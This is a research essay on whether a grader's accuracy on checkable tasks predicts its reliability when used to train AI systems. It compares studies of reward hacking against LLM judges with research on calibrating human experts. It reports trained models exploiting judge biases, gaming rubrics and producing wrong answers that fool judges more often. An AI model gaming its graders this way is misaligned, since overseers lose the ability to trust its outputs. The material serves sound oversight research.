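A model's explanation of its answer could help an overseer notice a mistake or make the mistake more persuasive. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to competition mathematics problems, some with the model's explanation and some without. The students were right 83.6% of the time without the explanation and 80.9% with it. Each figure comes from about 150 judgements, so the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the explanations helped.

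The justifications did help weaker judges. Three language models that had to answer without reasoning first were right 55% of the time when they saw only the answers and 85% when they also saw the justifications. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a justification is most useful when it gives the judge information it couldn't have worked out itself. A canary set of problems the grader can solve may therefore show little about how it uses explanations on problems it can't solve.

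Zhu and colleagues then used LLM judges to follow two open models through their training. The models' accuracy rose a great deal, but their justifications did not become consistently more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. On grade-school mathematics, when the judges had misjudged a wrong answer without a justification, seeing the justification from one of the models, Tulu 3.1 8B, corrected them 72% of the time before preference training and 60% afterwards. The decline was concentrated on wrong answers.

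This result complicates the example of the programs and summaries, because training on preferences made wrong answers harder to catch even in mathematics, where answers can be checked. A canary set might therefore sometimes give a warning. The size of the warning the company could expect is unknown, since the models in this experiment were not trained on summaries and then tested on programs.

The same study compared seven models on five benchmarks and found that the more accurate ones tended to give less useful justifications. This may be partly because strong models make mistakes mostly on hard questions, which are also hard to judge. Zhu and colleagues partly account for this by separating answers that judges could assess on their own from those they could not.

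### How well accuracy predicts the result of training

A company choosing a grader to train against might pick the one with the best canary score. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the system it trains. They built ten reward models from the same base, randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the true standard, optimized systems against the other nine, and measured how well those systems did by that standard.

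Reward models' accuracy on the original RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results when the models only picked the best of several answers, and 0.61 when they supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Wen, Lou and colleagues call the correlation weak, which seems too harsh for 0.75. But reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different results.

They also calculated the correlations by subject. The table shows how well accuracy in each subject predicted the results on ordinary chat requests:

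| Accuracy measured on | Picking the best answer | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Code | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Harder chat | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Accuracy on code predicted the chat results about as well as accuracy on ordinary chat did, which is encouraging for canary sets. Accuracy on mathematics was much less useful once the system was trained by reinforcement learning. It also failed to predict the mathematics results (correlation 0.15), so part of the problem is that heavy optimization makes results hard to predict from any accuracy score.

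All these figures may be too high for real graders, because random label errors raise correlations between subjects, as swapping labels did in the *RewardBench 2* controls. The "true" standard was also always another reward model, which in some comparisons had learned from corrupted labels.

Large differences in accuracy do seem to matter. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science. An LLM judge scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. Before training, one judge, GPT-4o mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on about 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. The other, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on about 92% of both. Mahmoud and colleagues kept the panel out of training and used it to check which of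 each judge's approvals were deserved.

Among the criteria for which the system had just started to earn credit from the weaker judge, the share that all three panel members rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the system trained against the weaker judge reached its best score partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain. The system trained against the stronger judge was still improving at the end. In this case, the judge that was more accurate before training was also the better one to train against.

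Even the stronger judge partly rewarded the wrong things. LLM judges with the rubric preferred the trained system's answers, but judges without it preferred the answers from before training. After training, the answers were more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise, and the rubrics covered those three qualities less well. If the company graded summaries by a rubric, its grader could apply every criterion correctly and still train the system to write worse summaries.

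Among accurate judges, differences in accuracy are less informative about which ones a model will learn to exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems against seven LLM judges while a hidden program checked the answers. One judge correctly assessed about 98% of the model's ordinary answers, yet on hard problems the model learned to exploit it in all three training runs. Another judge correctly assessed about 93%, and the model exploited it in only one of three runs.

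Lyu and colleagues found that which flaw a system exploits first depends on how often it already produces each flaw, multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the flaw with the highest product came first. The flaw the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Suppose the company's grader accepts one kind of misleading summary 90% of the time, but the system writes it only once in 1,000 summaries. The grader accepts another kind 30% of the time, and the system writes it 20 times in 1,000. The first kind gets 0.9 undeserved approvals per 1,000 summaries and the second gets 6, so training would probably amplify the second. A canary score averages over flaws and does not measure how often the system produces each one.

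This result comes from one small model, and Lyu and colleagues had to add the flaws to its earlier training data because it rarely produced them naturally. They also tested only known flaws in mathematics answers, so the rule may be less useful for flaws nobody has thought to look for.

### The same bias in two domains

The same blind spot in the same judge may matter in one domain and not in another. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased an LLM judge by adding a bonus to its scores for specific words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. They recorded the score without the bonus separately, to see when a model began to gain from the bias without doing the task any better. They trained Qwen3-4B under each bias on instruction following and on health questions.

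The system learned to exploit six of the eight combinations. It used the blessing phrases on health questions but not on instructions, and the special format on instructions but not on health questions, so a company that monitored only one of these domains would have missed one of the two problems. Wang and colleagues suspect that the system rarely produced the rewarded behaviour in the two cases without exploitation, and that longer training might have changed this. In the other six, exploitation began between steps 68 and 478 of training, and tended to begin earlier when the rewarded feature already appeared mostly in good answers, as a polite closing might.

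A second LLM judge might not have detected the harm from the self-praise bonus. After training on instructions with the bonus, the system scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 after training without it. But on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers, it scored 10.5 with the bonus and 8.5 without. The score without the bonus also came from an LLM judge, so it is a cleaner measure of quality but not a true one.

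### Scoring the overseer again on fresh work

The company could reply that it would score its grader again every month, on new programs and new summaries from the current system, rather than rely on one score from March. It would then see false approval on summaries rise from 10% to 63%. The experiments in this section detected drift in much the same way, by comparing the overseer's verdicts with a score kept out of training.

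To track a grader's accuracy as the system trains, the company has to test the grader on the system's new work. A grader whose weights and instructions haven't changed will give nearly the same verdicts on a stored set of programs every month, whatever the system has learned since. The company also has to repeat the test on both code and summaries, and for summaries that requires someone whose verdicts are better than the grader's.

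Adding another LLM judge may not catch wrong answers from a model that has learned to fool the first. Zhou showed such answers to judges from different developers, and they approved more of them than before training. Even when three judges had to approve an answer unanimously, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44%. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel did catch the drift, but its members were much stronger than the judge it was checking. A company that already uses the best available model as its grader couldn't assemble such a panel.

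Human experts could grade a sample, and a large drift would be easy to see. With 30 flawed summaries, a false approval rate of 10% would mean about 3 approvals, and a rate of 63% about 19. A smaller drift would take a much larger sample to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 10% to 15%, the company would need about 700 flawed summaries in each round. If a fifth of summaries are flawed, experts would have to grade about 3,500 per round. They would also need enough time with each one, since the evaluators in the 2024 reading experiment would have been a poor check.

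The company could instead put its checkable tasks under the same pressure as its summaries. It could train a separate copy of the system on programming, with the grader's verdicts as the reward, and use hidden tests to measure how far those verdicts diverge from the test results. Zhou found a version that needs no training. A model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and the judge chose among them. With one program per problem, the judge's approval rate exceeded the rate at which programs passed their hidden tests by 20 percentage points. With 16 to choose from, the gap was 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed hardly changed. Either test would show the company how easily its grader can be exploited on programs, but not which errors it misses in summaries.

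Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. They ask the system for answers while showing it the rubric, then measure how likely it would have been to write those answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the system learns what the rubric asks for. In all four of their training runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training judge's scores kept rising until the end or nearly so. The company could use this signal to decide when to stop training, but not to find out how many flawed summaries the grader was approving.

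## Human experts scored on questions with known answers

Long before there were AI judges, risk analysts had to decide how much to trust experts whose answers they could not check. They need to know how far radioactive material would spread after a reactor accident, or how much illness each food causes, and no measurement can settle such questions in time. In 1988, the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed scoring the experts on other questions from their field whose answers can be checked. Cooke calls this method the classical model. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes how its users have tested it on many panels of experts.

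### How the classical model sets the weights

The analyst prepares target questions, which are the ones the analyst needs answered, and seed questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the seed questions, but the analyst knows them or will learn them later. According to *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, which reports a World Health Organization study, panels typically answer 8 to 15 seed questions.

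Each expert gives three values for every question on both lists. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the first value, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 95% chance that it is below the third. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert judges their own uncertainty correctly, the true answer should fall in those intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time, respectively.

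The calibration score tests whether it does. The analyst counts how often the truth fell in each interval and measures how far the observed shares are from the expected ones:

distance = sum over the four intervals of: observed share × ln(observed share ÷ expected share)

The analyst then multiplies the distance by twice the number of seed questions and looks up the result in a table of the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would be at least that far from the expected shares by chance. A score of 0.01 means a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly about once in 100 times.

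An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. It compares the expert's probabilities with a background that spreads probability evenly over all the plausible answers:

information = sum over the four intervals of: expected share × ln(expected share ÷ share of the plausible range that the interval covers)

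Suppose one seed question asks how many cases of a food-borne infection a region recorded last year, and the answer is 60. Expert A gives 10, 50 and 90 as the three values, and expert B gives 90, 100 and 110. By default, the plausible range is the smallest one that contains the truth and every expert's values, with 10% added at each end, so here it runs from 0 to 120. A's information score on this question is 0.16 and B's is 1.36. To keep the example simple, suppose that these are also their averages over all ten seed questions. The full scores might look like this:

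| | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth below the 5% value | 0.5 questions | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 4.5 questions | 4 | 2 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 4.5 questions | 4 | 3 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.5 questions | 1 | 2 |
| Calibration score | | 0.83 | 0.014 |
| Information score | | 0.16 | 1.36 |
| Product | | 0.14 | 0.019 |
| Weight | | 88% | 12% |

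B's ranges are much more informative, but they miss the truth on five of ten questions. A has the higher product of calibration and information scores because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. Colson and Cooke note that calibration typically varies by a factor of about 10,000 within a panel of five experts, while a factor of two is a noteworthy difference in information.

The analyst then uses the weights to combine the experts' answers to a target question. Suppose A gives a 5% chance that next year's cases will exceed 90, and B gives 95%. The equal-weight average is 50%, and the performance-weighted average is about 16%. The analyst usually also ignores any expert whose calibration falls below a cutoff, chosen so that the combined panel scores as well as possible on the seed questions. If the cutoff excluded B, the estimate would be 5%.

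A earned that weight by accurately judging how little A knew. The company's canary score instead counts correct verdicts. To apply the classical model's test, the company would have to ask its grader how likely each program is to be correct, then check whether about 90% of the programs rated at 90% pass their tests.

The scores can greatly change a panel's estimates. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 seed questions and estimated the 30-day risk of death in a set of described cases. Only two of them, both surgical residents, had a calibration score above 0.05, and together they received 93% of the weight. The panel's estimates ranged from 21% to 63% across the cases with equal weights, and from 12% to 51% with performance weights. If the seed questions were a poor guide to judgement about these cases, the analysts nearly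 discarded seven people's opinions without good reason.

### Do the weights work on other questions?

The analyst fits the weights to the seed questions, so a good score on those same questions proves little. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, therefore tested the method on questions not used to set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies he examined. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur about 21% of the time.

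Cooke (2008) argued in *Response to discussants* that removing one question at a time is biased against his method. Colson and Cooke explain the bias with a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have performed equally well, so they get equal weight and the combined estimate is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined chance of tails drops to 32%. The analyst then tests that estimate on the removed tail. The same happens with every toss, because removing a result shifts weight towards whoever predicted it badly.

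Cooke instead divided the seed questions in half. He found 13 usable studies with at least 16 seed questions, set the weights on each half in turn, and tested them on the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. He put the probability of this by chance at 0.0012, but the chance of 20 or more heads in 26 tosses of a fair coin is 0.0047. Even that figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because each study supplies two comparisons with the same experts. Still, the result is harder to dismiss than Clemen's.

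Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng, who also removed questions one at a time, first found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, then no significant difference across 40. Justin Eggstaff and two colleagues tried every possible division of the seed questions in 62 studies, and performance weights did better in 45. Colson and Cooke say that Lin and Cheng did not report checking their code against the classical model's standard software, and that errors in Eggstaff's code affected a few cases.

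Colson and Cooke reused the corrected code on 33 panels from 2006 to March 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. For each panel, they set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible division. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 panels, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if the methods were equally good. The combined score with performance weights was typically 3.4 times as high as with equal weights on the questions that set the weights, but 1.4 times as high on the held-out questions.

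That remaining advantage came from narrower ranges. On held-out questions, the performance-weighted panel was worse calibrated, with about 75% of the equal-weighted panel's calibration score, but it had about twice the information score. The product of those two ratios is 1.5, close to the overall gain. The evidence conflicts on whether performance weighting brings the middle estimate closer to the truth. Cooke wrote in 2008 that an earlier test had found no significant difference, but Eggstaff's group later found that the performance-weighted estimate was closer in 74% of its held-out predictions.

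The average also hides some failures. In a panel called San Diego, performance weights scored 0.61 on the full set of seed questions, against 0.36 for equal weights, but scored less than half as well as equal weights on held-out questions. Across the 33 panels, the number of seed questions had almost no relation to how well performance weights did on held-out questions. They did better there when the panel had at least one well-calibrated expert. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in these panels were statistically accurate.

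All of these tests are limited as evidence about canary sets because the held-out questions are themselves seed questions, with answers that analysts can check. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that true validation would require observing the target quantities, which is rarely possible because people ask experts only when they can't observe them. The 33 panels therefore show that experts' scores on some checkable questions help predict their scores on others from the same field. Analysts still have to assume that target questions behave like seed questions, and they try to make this plausible by choosing seeds that are close to the targets. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, for instance, describes its seed questions as closely related to the quantities to be forecast. The company's programs are much less closely related to its summaries.

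### Calibrated or useful?

Clemen also asked whether the weights encourage experts to report their honest beliefs about each question. Cooke replied that rewarding individual answers and building a good combined estimate are different goals, and illustrated this with two imaginary weather forecasters. Each uses ten probabilities of rain, from 5% to 95%, and gives each probability on 100 days. When the first forecaster says 65%, it rains on 65 of the 100 days, and the first forecaster's other probabilities match the frequency of rain just as closely. It never rains when the second forecaster says 45% or less, and it always rains when the second says 55% or more.

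A common rule that scores each forecast separately gives the second forecaster 0.835 and the first 0.665. Cooke considers this a flaw in the rule, because the second forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong. But anyone who noticed the pattern would prefer the second forecaster, who always knows whether it will rain. If the company's grader behaved this way on summaries, its verdicts would be perfect but its stated confidence would be wrong, and the classical model would give it almost no weight. The company should therefore use the model's score only if it wants to rely on the grader's probabilities.

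### Experience with quick feedback

Analysts often have no seed questions and must judge an expert by the expert's experience. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters and nurses make good decisions quickly, expected to disagree about when experience deserves trust. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the person must have long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, because infants who are becoming ill show signs that nurses can learn. But Kahneman and Klein doubt that anyone can learn to pick underpriced stocks from public information, because the price would already reflect any reliable sign.

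A person can meet both conditions for skilled intuition in one part of a job and neither in another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors may be skilled with hard data such as accounts receivable but much worse with softer evidence such as indications of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Financial analysts may judge a firm's prospects well but be unable to tell whether its shares are cheap. Kahneman and Klein think fractionated expertise is the rule, and that it makes professionals overconfident because success at one task gives them confidence in the other. They warn that people can't reliably tell from their own confidence which of their intuitions are sound.

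This suggests the company should be cautious about human reviewers as well as AI graders. Programmers learn within minutes whether their code runs, so an experienced programmer's sense that code is faulty deserves some trust. But the same programmer may have read hundreds of research summaries and almost never learned which ones were misleading. If the programmer reviewed a thousand more programs, the company would learn a lot about how well they judge code and perhaps nothing about how well they judge research summaries.

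Wrong feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which gave them the disease and made his predictions come true. Similarly, when a reward model learns from people who like confident summaries, its training will confirm that confident summaries are good.

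The article also describes a 1970 study in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to decide which of 861 patients were psychotic and which were neurotic. The researcher fitted a simple formula to each clinician's decisions. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula weighs the same evidence in the same way every time. A reward model trained on people's verdicts might outperform those people for the same reason. But a formula still copies a clinician's consistent mistakes.

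Kahneman and Klein reviewed earlier research and did not measure how strongly skill at one task predicts skill at another. They also wrote about intuition, where an answer comes to mind without deliberate analysis. A reviewer who checks a summary against the paper line by line may need less experience with misleading summaries than one who relies on a first impression. Kahneman and Klein's conditions are more useful for deciding where to expect lower accuracy than for estimating how much lower it will be.

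### Knowing when one is right

A reviewer's sense of when to be unsure might carry over from programs to summaries even if their accuracy doesn't. If so, the company could send only the doubtful summaries to an expert. Psychologists study this ability as metacognition, and distinguish bias, which is how confident a person is overall, whatever their accuracy, from sensitivity, which is how much more confident they are when right than when wrong.

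Sensitivity is hard to compare between tasks because people can more easily tell their own right answers from wrong ones when the task is easy. Researchers therefore often use metacognitive efficiency, which is the skill a person with perfect insight would need to give equally informative confidence ratings, divided by the person's actual skill at the task. A ratio of 1 means the person's confidence uses all the information behind their answers, and a ratio of 0.5 means much of it is lost.

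*Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues, 2020) starts from a conflict in earlier results. In a meta-analysis of 19 experiments, people who were good at knowing when they were right on one perceptual task tended to be good at it on another, with an average correlation of 0.55. Between perceptual and memory tasks, the average correlation was only 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. But many of those experiments had few participants, and some compared tasks with different formats.

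Mazancieux and colleagues tested 181 young adults on four tasks, each with 40 two-choice questions. The participants remembered pairs of words, answered general-knowledge questions, judged which of two circles held more dots, and combined letters and numbers in their heads. After each choice, they rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. People who were more confident on one task were also more confident on the others. Metacognitive efficiency was correlated in five of the six pairs of tasks, including some where accuracy was not correlated. This is evidence for a partly general ability, but 40 choices per task are few for estimating efficiency, and the team changed its preregistered analysis.

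Later studies also disagree about efficiency. *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence* found a correlation of 0.40 between efficiency on general knowledge and on recognition memory, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 0.6. *Intention offloading* found that efficiency was correlated between two perceptual tasks but not between perception and memory. Results for overall confidence are more consistent. *Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory* again found it closely correlated across perception and memory tasks.

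If these results extend to professional work, a reviewer who is overconfident about programs will probably be overconfident about summaries, and the company could allow for that. But it could not rely nearly as much on the reviewer's sense of which particular summaries are doubtful. Under the shared-skill model, at a correlation of 0.4, the reviewer with better insight on one task is also the better one on the other only somewhat more often than chance. In the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, working with a chat assistant even changed people's calibration in opposite directions on two reading and knowledge tests.

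All of these tasks have right answers, which researchers need to score confidence. For choices without right answers, *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making* suggests treating confidence as a person's estimate of how likely they are to make the same choice again. Researchers could test such estimates on research summaries by showing reviewers the same summary twice. But a reviewer could get a perfect score while being fooled by the same fluent overstatement both times.

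### What carries over to AI judges

The classical model's rule for choosing questions may be its most useful part for the company. Seed questions should come from the same field as the target questions, and the experts shouldn't know the answers. By that rule, programs are a poor choice for testing a grader of research summaries. Summaries of finished studies newer than the grader's training data, like the research projects that Bowkis and colleagues suggest using, would be better.

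Human experts have time for perhaps ten seed questions, and removing one can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more. A company can test an AI grader on thousands of questions for little money, so luck would affect the grader's score much less. But graders that share a base model or training data aren't independent experts, so adding more of them to a panel helps less.

The panel evidence supports using a canary set to rank graders more than using one to estimate their accuracy or warn of a decline. Weighting experts by their seed scores generally worked better than weighting them equally, which is what a company choosing among graders wants to know. The panels give less support for estimating accuracy, because performance weights lost much of their apparent advantage on held-out questions, and all of it in San Diego. They provide no evidence that a canary set can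 warn of a decline, because Colson and Cooke's tests divided questions that an expert had answered for a single study. Nobody scored the same expert again months later to see whether a decline on one kind of question accompanied a decline on another.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions are easier to check for an AI grader than for a person, because its developer knows what feedback it received in training. If the grader learned from test results on code and from preference labels on summaries, it had clear feedback on code and possibly misleading feedback on summaries. The research on people can't show whether a grader's skills are divided as sharply as an auditor's, but mathematics-trained graders brought only small gains in law and history, which suggests that at least some graders' skills are. The studies of metacognition are even further from the company's case. If a grader's confidence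 reflects its accuracy on code, the company would have to measure directly whether the same is true on summaries.

Risk analysts also have an advantage over the company, because a volcano doesn't change in response to what experts believe about it. A sign of an eruption that was valid last year is probably still valid. A system trained for approval does change in response to its evaluators, as it did in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment, so an expert with years of quick, clear feedback may be unprepared for the system's new work.
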